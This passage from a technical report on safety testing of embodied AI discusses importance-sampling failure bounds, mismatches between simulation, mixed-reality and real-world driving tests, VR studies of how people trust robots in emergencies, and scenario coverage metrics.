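The method developed by Arief and colleagues assumes that danger increases steadily. If the system copes with one situation, it must also cope with any situation that is milder in every respect. The method then works like this:

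1. An ordinary search collects examples of safe runs and failures.
2. A neural network learns the boundary between them. The method then adjusts the boundary until it counts a situation as safe only if it is milder than one the system has already handled.
3. An algorithm finds the most probable point in each part of the presumed failure region, and importance sampling concentrates on all of those points.

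If the assumption is true, the presumed failure region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. In the experiment with two failure regions, the bound was valid even though the search that supplied the examples had missed one region. For a simulation of one car following another, the team calculated that the method needed 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, while random testing would take 3.7 months to do the same job.

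The assumption makes sense for braking, since a car that can stop in 10 metres can also stop in 20. It makes less sense for software bugs. Autoware's roundabout fault, for example, appeared only when the other car was in one particular position. The assumption also fails for the fault in the bell-curve example, where gentler braking led to a crash. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't apply to such cases.

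Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid that assumption by drawing a share α of the tests from situations where they expect failures and the rest from ordinary operation. Every situation then occurs in the tests at least (1 − α) times as often as in reality, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the tests are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 2, compared with 500 million in the bell-curve example.

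Because the weights have a known limit, the team could prove an upper bound that holds for any number of tests N:

upper bound = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)]

Here V is the variance of the weighted results and 1 − β is the confidence level. The middle term shrinks when the targeted tests are well chosen. The last term allows for rare failures that the tests may have missed.

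Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million tests, the method gave an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing. The true rate was about 1.37%. Some failures fell outside the region where they had expected them, but the ordinary tests could still find those. The improvement is small, and failures that happen more than 1% of the time are hardly rare.

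The formula's result is much less encouraging for the red-light example. With 1,000 tests, half of them ordinary, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.7% per crossing, even though the estimated failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷. Nearly all of the bound comes from the formula's last term. Reducing the bound to one failure per million crossings would take more than 20 million tests. Random testing could reach the same bound with 3 million crossings if none ended in failure.

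The bound is so high because the method assumes nothing about ordinary crossings. Only tests of ordinary crossings can rule out an unknown fault in them, and half the tests covered red-light runners instead. A large speed-up therefore depends on a good reason to believe that the failures occur in the situations the testers focus on. Arief and colleagues base this belief on the assumption that danger increases steadily, while the Michigan team rely on their model of which situations are dangerous.

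Even a certified bound holds only if the simulator or test track is close enough to the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right, according to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* by DNV, the assurance company that helped to develop the mixed method. If red-light runners are five times as common as the testers assume, a certified bound on the crashes they cause could be five times too low.

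## Do results in mixed reality match results in reality?

A crash rate calculated from staged hazards is accurate only if the system behaves in the test as it would on the road. In their survey of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues name two errors that follow when it doesn't. *False confidence* means the system passes the test but would fail in reality, and a *false alarm* means it fails the test but would pass in reality.

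A false alarm wastes money because engineers look for a fault that exists only in the simulator. False confidence is worse because it lets vehicles with a real fault onto the road. It is also harder to discover, since developers can repeat a failed test with real equipment to see whether the failure was genuine, but few would repeat thousands of tests that the system passed.

### Where the gap comes from

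The *perception gap* is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The *actuation gap* is the difference between how a simulated vehicle and a real one respond to the same command. Both can contribute to a *behaviour gap*, in which the car drives differently in the test than in reality. The test result may still be the same. For example, a car that stops three metres short of a pedestrian in simulation and four metres short in reality passes both times.

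The actuation gap can be large in violent manoeuvres. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated and a real J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the way it is travelling. The real car slid to an angle of 87.6°, close to the simulated car's angle of about 85°, but it turned at no more than 40° per second, while the simulated car reached 208° per second.

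Speed explains part of the difference. A failed J-turn can roll a car over, so the team ran the real trials where the risk was lowest, and the car's top speed was 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation. Scaling the simulated figure down in proportion to speed still gives about 90° a second, more than twice the real figure. Any team that checks a simulator against reality has a similar problem, because the manoeuvres that are safe to measure are milder than the ones it most needs to simulate correctly.

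### The same course, tested four ways

The most direct evidence on mixed reality comes from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who drove a small robot car around an indoor track. They ran the same driving programs on the same courses in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and reality. In mixed reality, the room, floor and lane markings were real, and only the obstacles were virtual.

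The team tested two driving programs. One was an end-to-end neural network trained on nearly 180,000 camera images, all based on 50 laps of one room. The other was a modular program that found obstacles by grouping lidar points, then planned a path around them.

Each of the three courses had two stationary obstacles. On the easy course, both stood on straight stretches in plain view. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. The third course was in an unfamiliar room, with a different floor colour, thinner lane markings, no centre line and a more cluttered background. The team skipped vehicle-in-the-loop tests there because they expected the new room to affect mainly perception.

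A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Course and driving program | Reality | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
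| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as reality in every row. Simulation overstated the end-to-end program's failures on the hard course and understated them in the unfamiliar room. A developer therefore can't correct for this simulator's errors by assuming that it is always too strict or always too lenient.

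Two tests can have the same number of failures but different kinds, so the team also looked at what went wrong and where. On the hard course, the modular program hit an obstacle twice and left the track twice in both reality and mixed reality. The collisions happened at the same obstacle, but the car left the track at slightly different points. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures involved a different obstacle and a different stretch of track, so they were mostly different from the real failures even though the totals in the table partly agree.

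The routes matched less closely than the pass-or-fail results. The team measured how far apart two routes get when followed in order from start to finish. For the end-to-end program on the hard course, the simulated route was 3.25 metres from the real one, and the mixed-reality route was only 0.30 metres from it. For the modular program, the distances were 1.37 and 0.84 metres. On a track about four metres across, 0.84 metres is a sizeable difference, even though the failure counts were identical.

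### Locating the cause

Comparing neighbouring columns of the table shows which part of the simulation caused the false alarms. Going from software-in-the-loop to vehicle-in-the-loop replaces simulated motion with real motion. Given the same throttle commands as the real car, the simulated car covered a distance that was wrong by 30% on average, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors, but the end-to-end program still failed every run.

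The failures disappeared when testing moved from vehicle-in-the-loop to mixed reality, which replaces most of the simulated image with a real one. The program had learned from real images, and the simulator's images looked quite different. On a common similarity scale, where 1 means identical, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones.

The modular program did the opposite, failing in reality and passing in simulation. To find out why, the team bypassed its perception module, gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, and repeated the hard course eight times each in reality and in simulation. Failures in reality fell from four to none, and there were still none in simulation. So the planner and the car could handle the course, and the problem was the perception module, which detected the obstacles late. This weakness had not shown up in simulation because the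 simulated lidar data was cleaner.

Bypassing perception also brought the simulated route from 1.37 metres to within 0.25 metres of the real one. The simulator was accurate enough to test the planner but not the whole system.

The experiment shows that object-level injection can hide failures. If the team had tested the modular program only with exact obstacle positions, the program would have passed all eight runs on a course where it really fails about half the time. Liu and colleagues found that the Lincoln's crashes at Mcity matched those in simulation, but both sets of tests also bypassed perception and used virtual traffic, so the match is not evidence that either agrees with reality.

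### How far the small car can be trusted

Four failures in eight runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Equal counts are also weak evidence that the real and mixed-reality rates are equal. If the true rates were 40% and 60%, the two counts would match about 14% of the time, compared with 20% if both rates were 50%. Five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

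The experiment is stronger evidence that simulation can mislead than that mixed reality is accurate. If the end-to-end program had the same failure rate in simulation as in reality, it would fail all five runs in one and none of the five in the other less than once in 100 experiments. The bypass result is weaker, since a split of four out of eight against none out of eight would occur by chance about 8% of the time. It is still persuasive because the late detection of obstacles explains it.

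The test conditions also made it easier for mixed reality to match reality. The obstacles stood still, there was no other traffic, and the car moved at walking pace or slower, so a short delay barely changed where a virtual object appeared. The mixed images scored 0.93 for similarity to real ones, but a high score was almost guaranteed because most of each image came from the real camera.

A more useful measure is how closely the outline of a virtual obstacle matches that of a real one in the same place. The team divided the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. A single obstacle in the centre of the view, 1.2 metres away, scored 0.90. A pair placed side by side at 1.6 metres scored only 0.29, probably because the virtual camera didn't reproduce the real lens's distortion towards the edges. A poor match there matters because many traffic hazards,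 including red-light runners, enter from the edge of the view.

Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's simple graphics may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but they tested neither.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

An earlier experiment used a full-size car but no mixed reality. Fremont and colleagues compared tests in pure simulation with tests on a real track, where a dummy on a moving platform represented a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

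The team simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% were unsafe. They then tested seven of them on the track: two unsafe, three safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe. They ran each of the seven two to five times, for 23 runs in all.

| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

The paper reports that 62.5% of the runs that simulation predicted to be unsafe were unsafe on the track (five of eight), and 93.3% of those it predicted to be safe were safe (14 of 15). With so few runs, the true figures could be anywhere from 24% to 91% for the first and from 68% to nearly 100% for the second. Simulation was still clearly useful for choosing track tests, because two cases out of 1,294 produced five of the six unsafe runs, including the only collision.

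The only case of false confidence was a near miss. In simulation, the pedestrian and the car stayed 5.85 metres apart. On the track, the distance fell to 1.94 metres in one run but stayed close to the simulated figure in the other two.

Because nearly all the simulated cases were safe, a low rate of false confidence, here one error in 15 cases that were safe in simulation, can matter more than a high rate of false alarms. If the team had taken 1,000 random cases to the track and the error rates had stayed the same, about 12 of the 20 cases that were unsafe in simulation would have been unsafe on the track. So would about 65 of the 980 that were safe in simulation, which means most of the real failures would have come from tests the car had passed in simulation. The true number would probably be well below 65, because the one error came from a case the team had picked for its similarity to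 unsafe ones, and the clearly safe cases produced none.

### When reality disagrees with itself

Some of the mismatches came from variation between track runs rather than from the simulator. Both of the unsafe cases were unsafe in some track runs and safe in others. In another case, the closest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

One reason was that the platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at a set time, so someone watched a countdown and pressed a button. To remove that source of error, the team simulated the actual timings from four track runs, five times each. The real car's route still differed from the simulated ones by about a metre on average. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

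The five simulations of each run also differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4 metres on average. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

This limits how high any agreement rate can be. If a car fails a given test half the time in reality, two real runs of that test will give the same verdict only half the time, and no simulator can predict a single run any better. Testers should therefore repeat each case and compare failure rates instead of single verdicts. But repeating tests on a track takes a lot of time and labor. Fremont's team needed about eight people for half a day to set up the scenario, and another half-day for around 25 runs.

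Replaying the track data suggested why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Better sensor simulation alone would not have exposed most of the other five failures.

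### What 235 studies measured

To count false alarms and false confidence, testers need pairs of simulated and real runs judged by the same criterion. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies, of which 179 tried to reduce the reality gap and 132 measured it, including 76 that did both. Of the 103 that only tried to reduce it, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether they had succeeded.

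Most studies compared something other than verdicts. The survey groups the measurements into four main families:

| What the study compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as image similarity or detection accuracy | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or route | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses | 34 |

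Only 61 studies used more than one family, nine used at least three and three used all four. Even a study that uses all four may not show how they are connected. A difference in the images matters to a tester only if it changes how the car drives enough to change the verdict. The survey's data don't show how many studies checked whether differences in the images affected the driving and, in turn, the verdict.

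Realistic images can't prove that a mixed-reality test will give the same verdict as a real-world test. Better shadows may not change how the car steers, while a slight timing error can turn a near miss into a collision. A simulator that reproduces a recorded drive perfectly may still be inaccurate once the car leaves the recorded route.

Agreement between two simulators cannot replace a comparison with real-world results, because both simulators may have the same error. Running one simulator many times reduces the random error in its results but does not reduce any systematic error.

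The survey calls for collections of paired runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail and separate routine cases from borderline ones. Borderline cases matter because two methods can agree almost perfectly on tests the car passes easily, yet disagree on most of the difficult ones.

### Newer agreement figures

More realistic images can nevertheless make a large difference. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares real drives with two simulations of the same course, one using a simulator's ordinary graphics and the other using scenes reconstructed from camera recordings. The car never finished the course with the ordinary graphics, but with the reconstructed scenes it finished every time and stayed closer to the real route. These preliminary results are consistent with the false alarms on the small robot car's hard course, and suggest that testers may be able to avoid some of those false alarms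 without using a real car.

A high agreement rate between simulated and real tests can be weaker evidence than it seems. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tested AI systems that answer questions about pictures of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The researchers recreated 53 computer-generated scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a doll in place of a baby. Three people who had not worked on the method judged that every recreated scene matched its original. A BMW prototype then answered the same 12 questions about both images in each pair, and its answers agreed 89% of the time.

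The 89% agreement figure counts individual answers, but a test failed if even one answer was wrong. If the disagreements were spread evenly, all 12 answers would agree for only about a quarter of the scenes (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25). The real share is probably higher because the disagreements were spread unevenly. The prototype's answers were consistent about the driver's expression and phones, but often differed about luggage behind the front seats and a black belt on a black shirt. An average over all the questions can hide serious errors, because a missed seat belt matters more to safety than a misread expression.

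The figure also covers only still images from one model of car, without closed-loop testing. Some of the disagreement may have come from the prototype, which gave consistent answers just over 90% of the time when shown the same image repeatedly. The researchers reduced this effect by asking three times and taking the most common answer.

Sorokin and Friedl then tried to make the generated images more realistic. Copying the colours and blur of a real photograph raised the agreement rate by 2.6%. More powerful image generators made convincing pictures but sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera angle. A picture that no longer shows the scene the tester specified is useless for testing.

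*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a driving program made the same decision to go or stop in 99.0% of comparisons between an original camera image and a version produced by a generative world model. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of only 15 centimetres. But each comparison used a single image, whereas in the paper's simulation the program made a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or about 19 times in ten seconds. If disagreements occurred at random, about one ten-second drive in six would contain at least one. Most would probably be harmless, but one at the moment a pedestrian steps out could change the result of the test.

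In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), researchers at the carmaker and electronics company Xiaomi compared whole drives by six versions of a driving program in a world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both for hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because higher scores in simulation went with fewer of these events on the road.

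Six versions are very few for a correlation, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from about −0.99 to −0.2. Xiaomi also presents the two kinds of bad driving as examples, so the match may be worse for other kinds.

Xiaomi ran both sides of the comparison on its own product. An independent check would require access to the driving software, the simulator and the road results, and companies have commercial reasons to keep all three private. Academic work is often no easier to check, because 188 of the 235 studies in the survey released no code, data or other materials.

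A correct ranking helps Xiaomi choose the best of the six versions, but it can't be used to tell whether that version is safe enough. All six could brake late ten times as often on the road as in the simulator and still come out in the same order.

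## What can virtual reality show when people are part of the event?

In most of the tests so far, the people around the machine were dummies, scripts or statistical models of human behaviour. These substitutes work when testers already know how people behave, but they are much less useful when the danger depends on how someone reacts to the AI, because few records of such reactions exist.

With a headset, testers can put a real person in a hazardous situation while keeping the danger virtual. A pedestrian might step out because a driverless car seems to be slowing down for them, or a factory worker might reach past a robot arm that has always stopped before. Someone escaping a fire might follow a robot away from the nearest exit. An operator might approve an AI's mistake because its last hundred recommendations were right. Programmers could simulate a person doing any of these things, but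 the result would depend on their guess about how often people do them.

### Studying reactions to AI

Wienrich and Latoschik favour XR because an AI's appearance affects how people treat it, and a virtual AI is easy to alter. Films have shaped many people's ideas about AI, and the same software may get a different reaction in a humanoid robot than in a smart speaker. Wienrich and Latoschik's quiz-game experiment revealed an "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit a simple program with human-like understanding. This would matter for safety if people who overrate a system also check it less.

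Most studies are less ambitious. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviews ten years of XR research on social robots, meaning robots that communicate with people. The search returned 6,527 articles, including duplicates, and only 33 met the review's criteria. In 15 of the 33, participants didn't interact with the robot at all, and in 12, a hidden person controlled it. Questionnaires were the most common way to collect data (29 studies), followed by observation (25). Only seven studies took physiological measurements.

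A participant who only watches a robot can say whether it seems trustworthy, but researchers don't learn whether that person would get out of its way. When a hidden operator controls the robot, participants react to a human's decisions, so the study can't reveal the AI's mistakes. The review excluded industrial robots, where practice may be different.

Virtual robots also can't touch anyone, which is a problem when the test involves a worker beside a robot arm. *XR3* (Wang, Belardinelli and Gienger, 2026) describes a way to add touch. The participant sees a virtual robot, while an operator in the same room wears a second headset and controls the robot's arms by moving their own. When the robot appears to touch the participant's hand, the operator actually touches it. The team was still running a pilot study when it wrote the paper. The method suits a tap on the palm, but it would be irresponsible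 to use it to reproduce a blow from a heavy arm.

The type of display can also affect the results. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (Tornberg, Torck and colleagues, 2026), people controlled a mobile robot that moved objects between rooms. They reported less mental effort and frustration when they could see their real surroundings than when they were in full VR. An operator who misses a fault in VR might therefore have caught it at a real control desk.

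Some experiments on operators need little physical realism. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes one in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them, even though the researchers had warned them that its advice could be wrong. The advice was random. This is good evidence that people defer to an AI they have just started using, but an operator who has used one for months might defer more or less.

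People can also act as judges in VR. In simulation, a self-driving car often passes a test if it stays in its lane, even if it runs a red light. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, had 50 people watch such tests, partly from a virtual driver's seat. Their safety ratings varied with the complexity of the test and with whether they could control the car's speed. Ratings like these can expose a bad pass criterion, but they measure only how safe the car seems to people.

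### Robots against an armed attacker

Researchers can't study some events with the people who would really cause them. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) asked whether robots could delay an armed attacker in a school until police arrived. Men from a university played the attacker in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a real attack. They wore headsets, sat in a swivel chair and moved by making walking motions with their feet. After training and a tour of the building, each had five minutes to shoot as many virtual students and teachers as possible.

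The researchers used two virtual robots, one on each floor, to try to obstruct the attacker. A passive robot followed five metres behind him. An aggressive one raced to where a computer model predicted he would be in five seconds. The researchers also varied the distraction: the robot's presence alone, flashing lights and a siren, or lights, a siren and puffs of smoke. In pilot tests, people rarely noticed a passive robot without smoke, so the researchers dropped those combinations. That left four groups with robots and one without, each with 30 men.

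| Group | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive robot, presence only | 32.1 |
| Aggressive robot, lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The aggressive robot with smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 24 fewer victims, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all four robot groups, the reduction was 25.5%, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

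Most of the benefit seems to have come from the smoke. Lights and a siren made no significant difference, but adding smoke to them cut the number of victims by 35.6%. With smoke, the aggressive robot did not do significantly better than the passive one. No group had smoke without a robot, so the experiment can't show how much the robot itself contributed.

The 46.6% figure also depends on the comparison group. McClurg and Wagner write in one place that the group without robots came from an earlier study. If so, other differences between the two studies might explain part of the reduction, though they wouldn't affect comparisons among the robot groups.

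The virtual robots had advantages over real ones. They always knew where the attacker was, had no sensor errors or delays, and could move 30% faster than he walked. The virtual students followed fixed rules, and the researchers leave open whether smoke would slow real students' escape.

### What acting a role can show

A man playing an attacker in virtual reality still uses his own eyes, hands and reflexes, so if virtual smoke makes it harder for him to see and aim, real smoke would probably do the same to an attacker. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what an attacker would choose to do. The participant is following instructions, risks nothing by ignoring a robot and has no chance to plan for it. A real attacker who knew about the robots might destroy them.

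McClurg and Wagner reply that attackers in schools usually behave calmly and deliberately, which makes the role easier to act than it might seem. They cite their earlier study, in which role-players matched real attackers in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. But those attacks involved no robots, so the match can't confirm that role-players would react to a robot as real attackers would.

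Virtual danger can still upset people. Of the 172 people who took part in the study, seven stopped because of emotional discomfort and 13 because of physical discomfort.

### The same numbers or the same order?

People playing pedestrians or evacuees are closer to playing themselves, and researchers can often compare their behaviour in VR with behaviour in the real world. VR has *absolute validity* if measurements from VR and the real world match, and *relative validity* if different conditions rank in the same order in both, even though the measurements differ.

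Suppose that 10% of real pedestrians step in front of a driverless car, and that a warning light cuts this to 5%. If the figures in VR are 20% and 10%, VR correctly shows that the light helps, but both figures are twice as high as in reality. These results are good enough for choosing between the two designs but not for calculating a crash rate, which would also come out twice as high.

In *Crowd Behaviour during High-Stress Evacuations in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2016), pairs of people who met in a virtual corridor took paths like those in a real one and tended to pass on the same side. But people in virtual crowds seemed to leave more slowly than people in real experiments, perhaps because they walked and accelerated differently. A designer could use such a test to compare two exits, but might overestimate how long an evacuation would take.

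Studies disagree on whether people cross streets in VR as they do in real life. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) cites a comparison by Bhagavathula and colleagues that found no significant difference between virtual and real settings in people's intention to cross or their perception of safety, risk and distance. That is encouraging, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. The review *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity* describes one study in which pedestrians accepted similar gaps between cars in VR but waited longer before crossing, and another in which they crossed more dangerously in VR.

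*Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians’ road crossing* compares VR with a field test and finds the same general tendencies in both, but safer behaviour in VR. It describes real-world checks as essential before drawing conclusions. Since VR makes people more careful in some studies and less careful in others, testers can't apply a standard correction to VR results.

One possible cause is that people misjudge speed. According to *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), people thought cars were moving faster in VR than in reality. A car 50 metres away at 10 m/s arrives in 5 seconds, but a pedestrian who thinks it is moving 20% faster will expect it in 4.2 seconds. This could explain the longer waits, though not the riskier crossings.

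Headsets also change how people look for cars. In *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023), a study with 62 participants, people reported turning their heads more than they would in the street because the headset blocked their peripheral vision. A driverless car that uses head movements to predict whether someone will cross could therefore get a misleading cue. Participants also saw a kerb but felt no step. For the most dangerous crossings, nobody can check whether people behave the same way in a real street, because that would mean letting a real car narrowly miss someone.

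### Following a robot that has already failed

Research on evacuation robots shows that screen-based tests can be badly misleading. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to escape from two mazes on a computer screen. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In the first maze, the robot led them straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit. Some participants could earn a bonus of up to $1 per maze, while others had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency.

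The table covers people who used the robot in the first maze and shows how many chose it again.

| Motivation | After good guidance | After bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

In the emergency version, nearly half of the people the robot had let down refused to use it again. In the cash version, fewer refused, and almost half of those who used the robot again did not report trusting it. Many of them said they were curious. The story around the test therefore affected people's behaviour, even though the basic task was the same.

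A physical experiment by the same group in 2016 had a very different result. The researchers filled part of a real building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although 13 of them had seen it guide them badly only minutes earlier. The researchers were surprised, according to GTRI (2016), the Georgia Tech research institute involved. If those 13 people had been as wary as participants in the on-screen emergency, the chance of all of them following the robot would have been about 1 in 5,000.

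Schneier, in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, quotes the researchers' explanation that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. But the two experiments differed in more than realism. On screen, the robot's earlier failure had usually led to people's virtual deaths, and they could decide calmly whether to use it again. In the building, it had failed at a harmless task, and people had to choose during an apparent fire. The contrast therefore doesn't cleanly measure the error that simulation causes. Still, a developer who relied on the on-screen result might have worried that people would ignore a good robot and overlooked the risk that they would follow a bad one, as they did in the building.

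*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a much fairer comparison, this time using VR. In matched real and virtual buildings, people followed a robot to a room and began reading an article. A fire alarm went off, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant exit instead of nearer, familiar ones. Exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot were closely similar in the real and virtual versions. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

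This is the best evidence here that VR can produce the right numbers as well as the right order. However, VR results that match reality for a fire alarm may not match it for thick smoke or gunfire. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* describes an earlier on-screen study of hotel evacuations in which people's exit choices matched reality in some scenarios but not others.

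Virtual tests seem more dependable for checking whether people understand a robot than whether they will obey it. In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (2016), by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 64 people watched robots give directions in animations, 64 watched on video and 48 watched in person. Understanding was similar across the three formats for all but one of the robot designs. But the paper cites earlier research in which people were less willing to carry out a robot's odd requests when they saw it on video than when it was in the room.

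### When people expect an emergency

Even if a virtual street were perfect, someone who puts on a headset for a safety experiment would still have reason to expect trouble, unlike someone who meets the same danger after months of routine.

Psychologists have studied long, uneventful watches since the Second World War. They found that people watching for rare signals, as radar operators do, start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Later experiments on visual search found that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

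Importance sampling is harder to rely on when people are part of the test. The weights correct for how often testers stage a hazard, but the correction only works if staging it more often doesn't change the chance of failure once it occurs. That is a reasonable assumption for software that stays the same throughout the tests, but a bad one for people, who notice how often things go wrong and may react differently as a result.

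Suppose an operator misses 5% of an AI's errors when one decision in ten is wrong, but 30% when only one in 1,000 is. A test with frequent errors, weighted to an error rate of one in 1,000, would give an estimate of 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ missed errors per decision. The true rate would be 0.001 × 0.30 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, six times as high.

Expectation can also make participants less careful. They know that a virtual car can't hurt them, so they may take risks they would avoid in the street.

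Researchers usually keep the hazard a surprise to participants. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a VR experiment presented to participants as a survey of possible new campus buildings. A robot shows each participant around the first building, where nothing happens for about five minutes. It also explains that they can explore freely and leave by any exit, so that nobody follows it later just because the simulation seems to require it. In the second building, the robot gets lost twice. Participants then fill in another questionnaire, and a few seconds later they hear gunshots. In a comparison group, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice.

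Research ethics limit the surprise, because the researchers tell participants when they give consent that the simulation might include a life-threatening emergency. Holbrook and colleagues are adding a suit that gives electric stimulation, so that virtual injuries hurt. This should make people take the danger more seriously, but putting on the suit may warn them that something painful is coming. The researchers haven't reported how much the quiet opening reduces participants' alertness.

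Physical experiments can hide the emergency better. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm during what participants thought was an ordinary robot experiment. But word spreads quickly on a campus, so Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, advises running such experiments over only a few days and nights.

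Surprise also works only once per person. If 30 participants each face one unexpected emergency and all react correctly, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 people. Surprise experiments can detect large differences between designs, but they need many participants to measure rare human errors. Repeating the emergency gives more data per person but makes it predictable. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia* acknowledges this weakness in its virtual crossings.

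Testers could instead give different groups different numbers of hazards and measure how quickly performance drops as hazards become rarer. They would still have to extrapolate from an hour in a headset to months at work.

For operators, a better option may be to add virtual hazards to their real work. Airport security systems already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Testers could insert wrong recommendations into the normal work of a person supervising an AI, as long as a safeguard stops the recommendations from taking effect. But these added errors make errors more common, so the test may keep operators more alert than they would otherwise be.

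## How much of the danger can such testing cover?

Even a perfectly realistic test covers only the situations that testers thought to run. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations that a test programme has run. This percentage depends heavily on how the set is defined, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of safety.

### What testers count

In the most literal sense, full coverage means testing every combination of a scenario's parameters. If a scenario has 12 parameters, such as the speed of another car, the distance to it and the height of the sun, and testers try five values of each, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. At one minute per test, one computer would need 464 years to run them all. A thousand computers could finish in six months, but each additional parameter would multiply the number of tests by five.

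*Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Twelve parameters form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,650. Each test covers 66 of these combinations, so a well-designed set of fewer than 50 tests can cover them all.

This works well if one or two conditions trigger most faults. But a fault might require low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothes all at once. Fifty tests can include at most 40% of the three-way combinations and 8% of the four-way ones. Most coverage arguments consider factors singly or in combinations of two or three, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026).

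Someone also has to choose the five values. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that general safety standards leave this choice to more specialised standards or to expert judgement. A coarse grid could miss the one relative position where another car trapped Autoware in the roundabout and still score 100%.

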